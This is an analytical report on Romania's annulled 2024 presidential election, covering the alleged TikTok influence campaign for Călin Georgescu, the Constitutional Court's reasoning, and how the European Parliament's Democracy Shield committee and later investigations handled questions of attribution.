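# The European Parliament's Democracy Shield committee and Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election

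## The annulled election and the committee set up after it

On 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, had won the first round after campaigning largely on TikTok. Romania's intelligence services then told the country's leaders that hidden organisers and undeclared money were behind his rise. On 18 December the European Parliament voted to set up a Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS), which examines interference in democratic processes across the EU. The committee heard evidence on the Romanian case in February 2025 and used it in a report that the full Parliament adopted on 15 September 2026.

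Arguments about the case often treat three separate questions as one: whether someone manipulated TikTok, whether a foreign state did it, and whether the court was right to cancel the vote. A campaign can use hidden payments and coordinated accounts without a foreign government's involvement, and a court can have good reason to suspect manipulation but lack the evidence or legal power to annul the vote.

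### The first round

Romanians elect their president directly, and if no candidate wins a majority, the top two go to a runoff. Georgescu, a former soil scientist, promised to end Romania's support for Ukraine and questioned the value of its NATO and EU membership, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* (2024). The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) puts him below 1% in the polls at the start of November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% in the last days before the vote. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *A double surprise in Romania* gives 9% as his best recent score.

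On 24 November Călin Georgescu came first with 22.94%, or about 2.12 million votes. Elena Lasconi of the reformist Save Romania Union came second with 19.18%, or 1.77 million, according to official results reported by Romania Insider (2024). The favourite, the Social Democratic prime minister Marcel Ciolacu, took 19.15% and missed the runoff by perhaps two or three thousand votes.

### From recount to annulment

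Two candidates asked the Constitutional Court on 27 November to annul the first round, and the next day the court ordered a recount of every ballot. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives this chronology in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). One complainant, Cristian Terheș, alleged illegal online campaigning on voting days, the use of bots and a large number of invalid votes. On 2 December the court confirmed the result. *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*, an analysis by the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, reports that the judges had found minor administrative errors, and that Romanian election law allows annulment only for fraud or irregularities that could change who wins or who reaches the runoff. The recount was unlikely to settle complaints about online campaigning,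 because it could show whether officials had counted correctly but not why people voted as they did.

Separately, on 28 November President Klaus Iohannis summoned the Supreme Council of National Defence, the country's top security council. It announced afterwards that cyberattacks had aimed to influence the election and that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure and preferential treatment. The council did not name him, but the press and the public easily recognised Georgescu, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of events in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

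On 4 December Iohannis declassified the notes the services had presented at that meeting. Two days later the Constitutional Court took the matter up again on its own motion and unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff and had cast up to 37,000 votes, according to OSW (2024), a Warsaw think tank.

### What the intelligence services alleged

The notes came from four institutions: the Romanian Intelligence Service, which works inside the country; the Foreign Intelligence Service; the interior ministry's internal protection directorate; and the Special Telecommunications Service, which runs part of the election's computer systems. Their allegations differed and, on some points, contradicted one another.

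Most of the first note from the Romanian Intelligence Service, the domestic agency, concerns TikTok. What users see there depends heavily on a recommender system, an algorithm that chooses which posts to show each person. Such systems tend to favour posts that already attract attention, so anyone who can fake early popularity can reach a much larger audience. The service described a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The organisers worked outside TikTok, on a channel of the messaging app Telegram, where they told subscribers which hashtags and emoji to use and how to alter a video so that TikTok's checks would treat it as original.

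This is an allegation of coordinated inauthentic activity, in which accounts act together under false pretences to make content look more popular than it is. TikTok's own figures, relayed in the same note, are far smaller and point partly to real supporters. TikTok counted 1,183 accounts that put one campaign hashtag on all their videos. Only 76 of them existed solely to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who posted of their own accord. Another 83 accounts had left 2,912 comments in a set pattern of emoji, and Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of those. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) relays further conclusions from TikTok's analysis: that an unnamed state actor had allegedly coordinated the activity, but that the people posting were "basically coordinated volunteers" and not a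 bot farm.

The interior ministry found that more than 100 influencers, with over 8 million active followers between them, took part from November in a paid campaign that carried no electoral label, according to *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), a report by the national news agency Agerpres. They were paid 400 lei (about €80) for every 20,000 followers. Most did not know that they were promoting a particular candidate; comments under their videos, some from apparently fictitious accounts, named the candidate. The ministry's timeline is hard to reconcile with the domestic service's account. The ministry identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and it dated the surge in views, to hundreds of millions, to the days after 25 November, when the first round was already over.

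The services reported that Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero, yet TikTok confirmed that a Romanian named Bogdan Peșchir had paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu, some of it after campaigning had officially ended. The Romanian Intelligence Service also put Peșchir's donations on TikTok at over a million euros, but gave neither dates nor recipients for them. Agerpres reported this sum as the cost of Georgescu's TikTok campaign.

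The second note deals mainly with cyberattacks. The Romanian Intelligence Service counted more than 85,000 attacks on election systems, launched through computers in over 33 countries, and found login details for election websites on cybercrime platforms of Russian origin. It considered the scale typical of a state-sponsored attacker but said it had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks had affected the election. The telecommunications service found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data in the systems for monitoring turnout and centralising results.

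Russia appears mainly in the Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024). The analysis describes how Moscow had interfered in other countries' elections and judges Romania a target of "aggressive hybrid actions" of the same kind, but it does not mention Georgescu.

Two other details suggested a link to Russia. TikTok had reported a network of accounts tied to the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted users in Romania and Moldova, and the interior ministry found that the influencers' script reused text from a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. Neither intelligence service traced the money or the instructions behind Georgescu's campaign to Moscow. Attribution, which means establishing who organised and paid for an operation, was therefore still unresolved when the court ruled. Russia denied involvement, and TikTok denied favouring Georgescu.

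### What the court found

The nine judges of the Constitutional Court of Romania gave their reasons in the ten-page *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024). They relied on Article 146(f) of the Constitution, under which the court oversees the procedure for electing the president and confirms the result. They refused to read this power narrowly, because the court also guarantees the Constitution's supremacy. They held that irregularities had tainted the election at every stage.

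The judges first found that the freedom of the vote had been violated. They held that voters had been unable to form their opinion on correct information because one candidate had been promoted aggressively, in ways that evaded electoral law and abused the platforms' algorithms, and because his material lacked the markings legally required on electoral advertising. They then held that this exposure had reduced the other candidates' online visibility in direct proportion, which violated equality of opportunity and therefore the right to stand for election. Lastly, they compared his declared budget of zero with the payments in the intelligence notes and found a breach of the rules on transparent campaign finance.

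The judges' sources for the facts of the campaign were the declassified notes, the candidate's own budget declaration and the common knowledge that campaigns cost money. They described no inquiry of their own, and they left out much of what the services had alleged. They did not list cyberattacks among the grounds for annulment, and they named neither Russia nor any other state, saying only in general terms that neither state nor non-state entities may interfere through electoral propaganda or disinformation. The Venice Commission nevertheless thought that external influence had been a factor in the decision, since the judges relied on a foreign intelligence note and invoked national sovereignty. Some later accounts wrongly present foreign interference as a finding of the court. International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*, for example, says the court concluded that Russian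 actors had meddled.

The annulment cancelled every step of the election, including the runoff votes already cast abroad. The government had to set a new date, and candidates had to register again. The judges also held that Iohannis should stay in office until a newly elected president took the oath, but he resigned in February 2025, and Ilie Bolojan served as interim president until the new president took office.

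### The legal dispute

Critics objected first to the reversal. The court had confirmed the result on 2 December under an election law that sets out who may request an annulment and by when. Four days later it annulled the election without a request and, as IFES noted, without explaining why it acted outside the legal deadlines. The court relied on its constitutional role and on the notes, which had become public only on 4 December. The Venice Commission partly supports this reasoning. It says that international standards neither require nor forbid a court to annul an election on its own initiative, and that evidence of manipulation that surfaces late can justify reopening a result. But it adds that such a power should be exceptional and clearly regulated, and Article 146(f) does not mention annulment.

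The court's handling of evidence is harder to defend. The commission said judges must state precisely which violations they found and on what evidence, and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. Iohannis had declassified the intelligence notes, so the public could read them, but could not check them because the underlying data stayed with the intelligence services and TikTok. The commission also wanted affected candidates to be able to submit arguments and evidence, even when a court acts on its own initiative. Georgescu complained that he had been given no chance to refute the accusations, and the judges recorded no submission from him.

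The judges also did not estimate how the irregularities had affected the result. The commission considered proof of an effect too high a hurdle, and asked only that a court acting on its own initiative explain why the irregularities may have affected the result. Georgescu led Ciolacu by about 350,000 votes, so the hidden campaign would have had to win him at least that many to explain his place in the runoff, but the judges did not argue that it had. They also did not argue that the irregularities could have changed who faced him, though so few votes separated Lasconi and Ciolacu that even a slight distortion could have done so.

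Of the judges' three grounds for annulment, campaign finance fits the commission's standards best. The commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, given the protection of free speech. It did not regard success on social media as a violation in itself, but undeclared support from third parties can be one. On campaign finance, the judges wrote only that the breach had raised suspicions about the fairness of the election.

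The commission explicitly declined to judge the Romanian ruling. In its commentary *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human-rights group APADOR-CH infers from the commission's report that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Lasconi also opposed the annulment, although she stood to gain from Georgescu's removal. According to OSW, she argued that nine million citizens had expressed their will, and she and her supporters suspected the court of helping the Social Democrats back into the race. IFES, however, warned that courts that interpret electoral law strictly may encourage those who manipulate elections.

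On 11 February 2025, three judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared Georgescu's application inadmissible, so they did not rule on the annulment itself. The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers the choice of a legislature, and the judges found that Romania's president is not part of the legislature because the president cannot initiate or adopt laws. The Convention's guarantee of a fair trial did not apply either, because the dispute concerned a political right rather than a civil right or a criminal charge.

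### The rerun

On 11 March 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, in a ruling separate from the annulment. Andreescu (2025) criticises this ruling, among others, in *The presidential elections of 2024/2025*. Annulment does not automatically lead to exclusion. The Venice Commission had found in 2009 that most of its member states let a candidate whose violations caused an annulment stand again.

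George Simion, of the right-wing Alliance for the Union of Romanians, won the new first round on 4 May. Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, beat him on 18 May with 53.6% of the vote. Simion conceded, then asked the court to annul this election as well, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The court refused, and Dan took office on 26 May, according to International IDEA. ODIHR's *Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025) reports that voting was generally calm and professionally run in the limited number of polling stations international observers visited, but that false information had circulated widely.

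### The committee and its powers

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed the European Democracy Shield in July 2024, before the Romanian crisis. Its purpose was to strengthen the EU against foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for deceptive and coordinated influence activity by foreign actors. The Commission presented the Shield, a package of measures that includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, on 12 November 2025. Parliament's committee has the same name but is separate from the Commission's package.

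The committee held its first meeting on 3 February 2025 and elected Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the liberal Renew group, as chair. Its four vice-chairs are Csaba Molnár of Hungary and Vasile Dîncu of Romania, both from the Socialists and Democrats; Sandra Kalniete of Latvia, from the centre-right European People's Party; and Stefano Cavedagna of Italy, from the European Conservatives and Reformists. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, became rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. These details come from the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*. In September 2025 Parliament extended the committee's term by six months, to 3 August 2026.

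A special committee examines a subject for a limited time. Its members can hold hearings, question commissioners and outside experts, and draft an own-initiative report with non-binding recommendations. They cannot force a witness to appear, pass legislation or overturn a national court's decision. They also do not enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and risks from their recommender systems. The Commission is mainly responsible for enforcing the DSA's rules on platforms of TikTok's size. The DSA allows it to demand data and impose fines, but not to decide whether an election is valid.

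A false claim about the committee spread online from the day it first met. Florian Philippot, a French far-right politician, told his followers on X that the Shield was a supranational body that would allow elections to be cancelled whenever a result displeased the EU, "as in Romania". Users shared the post more than 5,700 times. EBU Spotlight's *Viral claim European Democratic Shield can void national elections incorrect* explains that the Shield contains no mechanism for annulling an election, but the article confuses Parliament's committee with a group of commissioners that von der Leyen had set up in January 2025 to coordinate the Commission's work on democracy. Neither body has any power over national results. A Romanian court cancelled the 2024 vote under Romania's constitution.

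## What witnesses told the committee

The committee took up the Romanian case on 17 February 2025, two weeks after its first meeting. The European Parliament's agenda, *Förslag till föredragningslista* (2025), listed two witnesses for its one item on the Romanian presidential election: VIGINUM, the French state service that detects foreign digital interference, and Expert Forum, a Bucharest think tank that monitors elections and online disinformation. The programme that afternoon also included Germany's federal network agency, the EU's diplomatic service and the Commission.

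Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of VIGINUM, and Madalina Voinea, a disinformation analyst at Expert Forum, spoke to the committee, Manaud reported in *VIGINUM recommends creation of European ‘centre of excellence’ to help Member States*. Brillant's evidence was a report VIGINUM had published on 4 February.

### How the campaign worked, according to VIGINUM

VIGINUM, whose job is to protect public debate in France, studied Romania to find out whether someone could use the same methods in France. Its *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) draws mainly on published sources: the declassified Romanian notes, TikTok's statements, reports by observers and anti-disinformation groups, and Romanian and French journalism. VIGINUM added its own technical investigation of companies that had approached influencers. The report explains the alleged methods well, but it does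 not independently confirm the Romanian notes, because it takes many of its figures from them.

VIGINUM describes the campaign as astroturfing, in which a few coordinated accounts post so much about a subject that they look like a mass movement. The organisers used channels on the chat service Discord as well as Telegram, and had set up some of these groups as early as September 2022. They gave followers finished videos to alter before posting, because TikTok does not promote unaltered copies in its main "For You" feed.

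They also told followers to praise Georgescu in the comments under videos that were already popular in Romania, especially those of rival candidates. A comment takes less work than a video and reaches the audience of the video it appears under. When thousands of comments paired Georgescu's name with the same keywords, TikTok's recommender system detected a new trend and showed videos about him to more users, including people who normally watched something else. If those users watched or replied, their genuine interest added to the coordinated activity.

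VIGINUM offers some evidence that this technique can work. It cites the Center for AI & Digital Humanism, a non-governmental organisation, which found that much of the operation consisted of mass commenting, particularly under other candidates' posts. It also cites an experiment by the Romanian news outlet Recorder, in which a few thousand fake accounts gave one TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments. TikTok soon began suggesting the account to real users. The experiment shows that the technique can work, but it did not measure how much of Georgescu's audience came from it.

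Georgescu's followers and views on TikTok tripled between 10 and 24 November, and the hashtag #calingeorgescu gained more than 73.2 million views in seven days. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that the accounts promoting him had not gained followers organically. A presentation published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) gives a total of 782 million views for the hashtag, but this covers September to December, including the weeks after the first round, when people had an obvious reason to look him up.

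VIGINUM also repeats the Romanian Intelligence Service's claim about 797 long-dormant accounts. Each connected from its own internet address, so their addresses could not link them to one network. VIGINUM does not explain how the intelligence service knew that they belonged together.

### The influencers

The other half of the scheme relied on people with real audiences. VIGINUM cites the interior ministry's count of 130 influencer accounts that covered subjects such as fashion, beauty and entertainment. Many were fairly small. VIGINUM notes that influencers with 10,000 to 100,000 followers charge less than better-known ones and often have more receptive audiences.

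The clients found the influencers through FameUp, a Romanian marketplace that connects advertisers with influencers. FameUp named the clients as two organisations, Progresia and Fundament, but VIGINUM found no trace of either online. According to EDMO, the influencers received their money in virtual wallets that did not show where it came from. Some later confirmed payments ranging from a few tens to a few hundred euros.

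The influencers were given a script to encourage people to vote and describe an ideal candidate without naming anyone. They were also told to add three hashtags: #EchilibruSiVerticalitate ("balance and uprightness"), #Prezidentiale2024 and #unliderpotrivitpentrumine ("a leader who is right for me"). Most of the posts were not labelled as paid, which VIGINUM says broke European rules on paid partnerships, Romanian rules on electoral advertising and TikTok's own ban on political ads. EDMO notes that several influencers did disclose a paid partnership.

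A neutral hashtag could promote one man. Suppose a fashion influencer with 20,000 followers accepts 400 lei through FameUp, the rate the interior ministry reported. She films a short video urging people to vote, says a president should be balanced and upright, and adds #EchilibruSiVerticalitate. She may well believe she is helping to raise turnout, since that was the campaign's stated purpose. Coordinated accounts then fill the comments with messages saying that Georgescu is exactly the person she described.

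An influencer's followers see Georgescu's name in the comments and may take him for the audience's own choice. The burst of comments also makes the video look popular, so TikTok shows it to more people. Because the same accounts repeatedly pair Georgescu's name with the video's hashtag and keywords, TikTok becomes more likely to lead viewers from one to the other. If a hundred influencers post similar videos, the hashtag can direct a large audience to Georgescu even though none of them has mentioned him. The interior ministry reported that the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

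VIGINUM does not estimate how many views or votes this produced, and it acknowledges that overexposure online is not enough to explain a vote for a candidate. It also does not resolve a conflict in its sources. Much of its account of the influencers comes from the interior ministry, which had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok before the first round ended.

### Who paid

VIGINUM's investigation began with FA Agency, a supposedly South African firm that had emailed influencers offering €1,000 for a video. Le Monde had reported in December 2024 that FA Agency was a front for the Polish branch of Gambling Media Group, which markets online casinos. It also reported that the group had ties to Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising agency.

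VIGINUM found technical links that supported this. The websites of FA Agency and another apparent shell, Influe, shared an internet address and used the same method to hide an email address in their code. Influe's description of itself was almost identical to Gambling Media Group's. Job advertisements connected Gambling Media Group to Zlodei, and the two appeared to have registered at the same address in Kyiv. Zlodei's director had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia's invasion.

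The evidence therefore pointed to commercial marketing firms, and VIGINUM, whose purpose is to detect foreign interference, did not connect them to any government. It wrote that it was still not known who had sponsored the pro-Georgescu campaign, or what role FA Agency and the linked firms had played beyond recruiting influencers by email. It added that the Romanian authorities had only suggested that a foreign actor was involved.

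Some press reports were less cautious. *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote*, an article credited to the French broadcaster RFI, described VIGINUM's report as uncovering a large-scale Russian operation. In *When social media puts election integrity at risk*, Bortoletto (2025) attributed the campaign to "networks of external actors" and put the number of fake accounts at over 300,000.

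VIGINUM's report does not contain Bortoletto's figure. It gives the Romanian Intelligence Service's figure of almost 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts and TikTok's figure of 27,199 fake accounts, which had mainly promoted the Alliance for the Union of Romanians and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. Even with no overlap, the two groups would total little more than a sixth of Bortoletto's figure.

### Expert Forum on money and data

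Bortoletto reported that Expert Forum's speakers told the committee that manipulation on this scale needs substantial resources, so Georgescu's claim to have spent nothing should have raised suspicion. EDMO also contrasts his declaration of "zero funding" with leaked invoices. Georgescu denied using troll farms and said that volunteers had made him popular.

The witnesses were right to suspect the declaration, since TikTok had confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu. But the known sums are small enough that a wealthy private backer, and not only a state, could have paid for a campaign of this kind. At the ministry's rate, one post from each of the influencers, who together had about 8 million followers, would have cost roughly €32,000, though fake accounts and organisers would have added to that.

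Expert Forum also complained that researchers could not get the data they needed to investigate. TikTok lets approved researchers request data in bulk through an application programming interface (API). Expert Forum applied on 19 December 2024. TikTok usually answers within three to four weeks, but Expert Forum was still waiting when it wrote *Elections* (2025).

Even with approval to use TikTok's API, researchers would have received limited data. Expert Forum cites a 2023 comparison by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which found that the API returned 14 data points for each video, while software that copied TikTok's public web pages collected 118. TikTok's terms also required researchers to submit their work seven days before publication. Expert Forum had exposed coordinated pro-Georgescu accounts without the API. It feared that TikTok could have used the advance notice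 to interfere with the findings or prepare a campaign to discredit them, though it conceded that this was a worst case.

The DSA also requires large platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements. On the day before the first round, TikTok's archive had a total of 54,200 published or active ads in Romania, but users could not see who had placed them or what they contained. When Expert Forum searched for Georgescu's name, the results were Asian product ads and game reviews.

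Better access to public posts would still not reveal how TikTok's recommender system had handled Georgescu's videos. Expert Forum wanted researchers to be able to test the system with automated accounts and to study "heating", a practice in which TikTok employees manually boost chosen videos. It gave no evidence that anyone had done this for Georgescu. The Commission had already ordered TikTok to preserve data on the Romanian elections. Expert Forum asked for the order to cover at least all of November 2024 and for researchers to have access to the data. This was probably the most useful proposal either witness made, because TikTok's internal records could help show how much of Georgescu's reach was artificial.

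Expert Forum has continued this work, monitoring coordinated TikTok accounts during Romania's government crisis in April and May 2026 (Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu, 2026, *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok*).

### What members asked and officials answered

Tomas Tobé, the rapporteur, asked whether the EU needed its own intelligence agency, a kind of "European VIGINUM". Brillant opposed the idea, saying that protecting a country's digital public debate was a matter of national sovereignty. He proposed instead a European centre of excellence to help governments prepare for manipulation campaigns.

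The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which the Commission announced nine months later, is closer to Brillant's idea than to a European intelligence agency. According to Bressanelli's briefing for the committee, *European Democracy Shield* (2025), the Centre will share information, issue early warnings and support training, and member states can choose whether to take part.

Several members wanted the EU to make full use of the Digital Services Act against interference. Brillant called the law "a formidable lever" but said it was a tool for managing risks, not crises. Managing risks may prevent the next interference campaign, but it gives little help to a court that has to rule within days, as in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the vote less than two weeks after the first round.

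The German network agency's representative was more confident in the law, saying that the DSA offered "quasi-surgical" tools. Germany was to elect a new Bundestag six days later, and a recent stress test had suggested that it could hold the vote relatively safely. The representative saw the platforms as the weak point and said they needed to explain their recommender systems and political advertising, remove fake accounts quickly, and give researchers data before, during and after elections. Earlier that month, a Berlin court had ordered X to give researchers election data immediately.

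The Commission's representatives repeated that monitoring elections is a national responsibility and that the EU's role is to help national bodies cooperate and prepare. They and the EU's diplomatic service pressed for closer cooperation. It runs the Rapid Alert System, which governments and EU institutions use to warn one another about disinformation campaigns.

Neither Manaud nor Bortoletto reports any question about whether the Constitutional Court had been right to annul the election. The agenda left little room for one, since it tied the Romanian item to VIGINUM's report and listed no guests from the court or the Venice Commission. The committee's mandate also directed members towards interference. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* lists countering manipulated narratives from Russia among the committee's tasks.

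### Later hearings and studies

On 22 April 2025, the committee questioned researchers and journalists, mainly about Russia's methods of manipulating news and elections. The committee's chair, Nathalie Loiseau, said the EU was in a "hybrid war" with Russia, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and researchers call on EU to have ambition and credible resources*.

The committee scheduled a two-and-a-half-hour hearing for 20 May 2025, two days after Nicușor Dan won the rerun. It was to cover interference through online platforms, algorithmic manipulation and the platforms' responsibility for their effects on democracy. VIGINUM and Expert Forum had raised these issues, but the European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2025) has no separate item on Romania. Tobé was due to present his working document, an early step towards the committee's report, that afternoon.

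On 18 March 2026, the committee held a joint hearing with Parliament's civil liberties and constitutional affairs committees on a broader subject, elections in the age of AI. The European Parliament's *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (2026) lists three experts: Sofia Calabrese of the European Partnership for Democracy, Ines Narciso of the CyberPeace Institute and Juliane Müller of International IDEA. They had 15 minutes between them to present, followed by an hour of questions. The programme does not mention Romania, and the link to the case was fairly loose because VIGINUM had described paid influencers and coordinated comments in Romania, not AI-generated content.

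The committee also requested a study of the EU's existing defences. *Strengthening Resilience* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2025) calls Romania a prominent case among recent elections and gives it one paragraph. Bressanelli and Bernardi write that the court relied on intelligence reports about cyberattacks, undeclared funding and thousands of TikTok accounts, but they do not assess whether that was enough to justify annulment. Their summary could also mislead readers, because the judges did not list cyberattacks among their grounds. They recommend that the EU classify electoral infrastructure as critical, which would strengthen its protection against cyberattacks but would not prevent secret payments to influencers.

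## The dispute over who was behind the TikTok campaign

VIGINUM had told the committee how the campaign probably worked, but not who had sponsored it. TikTok, a US congressional committee, Romanian investigators and the European Commission have added evidence or arguments since the annulment. It is much easier to show that people ran fake or coordinated accounts than to show that a foreign state directed them, and proof of either would not show how many votes the campaign won.

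### What TikTok removed

On 3 December 2024, TikTok executives told members of the European Parliament that they had found two small clusters of accounts, each promoting a different presidential candidate. TikTok had removed both the previous Friday, five days after the first round, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Removes Covert Network Linked to Romanian Candidate* (2024).

The list grew over the next five weeks. In a running log called *Continuing to protect the integrity of TikTok during Romanian elections*, TikTok (2024) eventually described six covert networks aimed at Romanians:

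| Reported or removed | Accounts | Followers | Operated from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 22 | not given | Romania | criticism of the government |
| Late November | 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Călin Georgescu |
| Late November | 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent |
| December | 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberal Party |
| December | 68 | 2 | Moldova | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democratic Party |
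| December | 27,217 | about 70,800 | Turkey, according to TikTok's first report | the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR) and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu |

The follower count for the largest network comes from a later TikTok report quoted by VSquare, an investigative news site. TikTok first announced this network on 17 December, with 4,453 accounts, and had banned another 22,764 by 7 January. The accounts used invented identities and mostly wrote comments instead of posting videos. A company that sells fake engagement posted the comments for a paying client, whose identity and location TikTok did not know. InfoRadar (2025), a website of Romania's defence ministry, points out that TikTok removed the network only after the first round.

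TikTok also published much larger totals for its general policing of spam. Between 15 and 30 December it blocked more than 116,000 spam accounts from being created in Romania and removed 59,000 fake accounts. From September to early December it had blocked more than 400,000 and removed more than 115,000. The blocked accounts never posted anything, and TikTok did not say how many of the removed accounts had posted about politics, or about Georgescu in particular. Bortoletto's figure of over 300,000 fake accounts may come from adding up such totals.

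In a November statement, TikTok (2024) said it had removed over 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu and more than 650 impersonating other candidates. These counts have a similar problem, because an account that uses a politician's name may belong to a fan, a fraudster or an opponent.

### Evidence of coordination

TikTok's disclosures are good evidence that some coordinated inauthentic activity took place. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, yet it reported one covert network devoted to Georgescu and a far larger one that partly supported him.

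DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, also found evidence on Telegram, where several channels supplied supporters with clips. Its *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traces one of these channels, Propagator, back to 15 June 2024, five months before the vote. The channel's owners deleted its earlier content on 6 December, the day of the annulment, but DFRLab had already archived much of it. The channel shows planning, but a real supporter's personal account is not fake because it posts supplied clips, and political parties also send volunteers material to share.

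The disagreement is mainly about scale. The Romanian Intelligence Service had described 25,000 accounts tied directly to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok denied having any evidence of such a network, then disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts a month later. The numbers are similar, but the descriptions do not match well. The intelligence service described accounts that published electoral content for Georgescu and gained followers quickly, while the accounts TikTok found had about three followers each, mostly wrote comments, and mainly promoted AUR.

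Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that monitors elections, found more suspect accounts. Its paper *Manufactured Support* cites one, @iamcalingeorgescu, that appeared on 26 November and immediately gained 15,000 followers. The group took this as a possible sign of fake engagement, but the account opened two days after the first round, so it cannot help explain Georgescu's result.

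### The US House report

The best-known challenge to the Romanian authorities' account is an interim staff report that the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published on 3 February 2026. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* examines European regulation of online speech, using documents the committee obtained from technology companies by subpoena. It argues that TikTok's records undermine the claim of Russian interference, and that the European Commission used this claim to press TikTok into censoring political speech.

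On 28 November 2024 TikTok told Romania's media regulator that it had seen suspicious activity around videos that might be undisclosed paid promotion for Georgescu, but it did not connect the videos to Russia. On 7 December TikTok wrote to the Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of the alleged network of 25,000 accounts. By 13 December it had reported three covert networks to the Commission, none of them run from Russia. The only one that promoted Georgescu operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

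These documents weaken the case for a vast network, but they reveal less about Russia's role than the House report suggests. The report presents the 25,000 accounts as the key allegation of Russian interference, although the Romanian Intelligence Service had not said that Russia ran them. TikTok's denial therefore mostly concerns whether the network existed. The House report also says that TikTok's investigators consistently assessed that Russia had not run an influence operation for Georgescu, but the letters it quotes say only that TikTok had no evidence of one. TikTok can examine accounts on its own service, but it may never see a payment made elsewhere or an instruction sent in a private chat.

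The House report counts the networks as they stood on 13 December, four days before TikTok disclosed the first part of the network that promoted AUR and Georgescu. By January, TikTok had admitted that it could not identify the client. In November, it had removed 11 accounts that it linked to the Russian outlet Sputnik. TikTok believed these accounts belonged to an older network trying to return, and it did not say that they had promoted Georgescu.

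The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote in its second note that TikTok had concluded that an unnamed state actor coordinated the activity. TikTok's letters, as quoted in the House report, contain no such conclusion. Either the service misreported TikTok's analysis or TikTok gave the Romanians and the Commission different accounts. Publishing the original analysis would be the obvious way to find out.

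### What the House report says about censorship

The House report is more convincing on the Romanian authorities' demands to remove posts. TikTok complained to the Commission about the electoral authority's "very informal approach" and its broad reading of its own powers. In one request, officials objected to content because it was disrespectful to the Social Democrats, then in government. After the first round, regulators told TikTok to remove all material containing images of Georgescu. TikTok refused to take down private citizens' posts. Romanian officials also argued that one removal order applied outside Romania, and TikTok appears to have resisted that too.

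The evidence against the Commission is weaker. The House report shows that Commission officials called a meeting with platforms and Romanian authorities on 29 November, asked TikTok how it detected risks to the election, and later met its product team. These contacts put pressure on a company that faced large fines. In December, TikTok told the Commission that it would restrict content containing the words "coup" and "war" for 60 days, a measure that could easily have restricted legitimate criticism of the annulment. But the report quotes no message from the Commission telling TikTok to remove a particular post about the Romanian election.

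The House report relies partly on requests from fact-checkers. Funky Citizens, a Romanian group, flagged at least 334 videos in November and December 2024 and copied Commission officials into its messages. TikTok removed at least 153 of them worldwide for breaking its own rules. Some flagged videos said that the establishment had cancelled the election to stop Georgescu, a political opinion that many Romanians held. The report infers that the group had the Commission's tacit approval, but copying in officials does not prove that they approved. Funky Citizens was also TikTok's partner in a digital literacy campaign for the election.

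### The replies from Bucharest and Brussels

President Nicușor Dan answered that Russia's "malicious meddling" was not limited to one platform and was part of a long campaign to destabilise European democracies. Prime Minister Ilie Bolojan said the Constitutional Court had made a legitimate decision that nobody could now challenge, and that Dan owed his legitimacy to the millions who had voted for him. AUR leader George Simion used the House report to demand early parliamentary elections. Ernst (2026), in *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*, reported all three responses.

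Neither Dan nor Bolojan dealt with TikTok's records. Bolojan's answer concerned the legality of the annulment and the later election. Dan was right that evidence from one platform could not rule out Russian interference by other means. But although Romanian officials said NATO, the EU and the UK had documented a pattern of Russian interference across Europe, that pattern does not show who organised this campaign.

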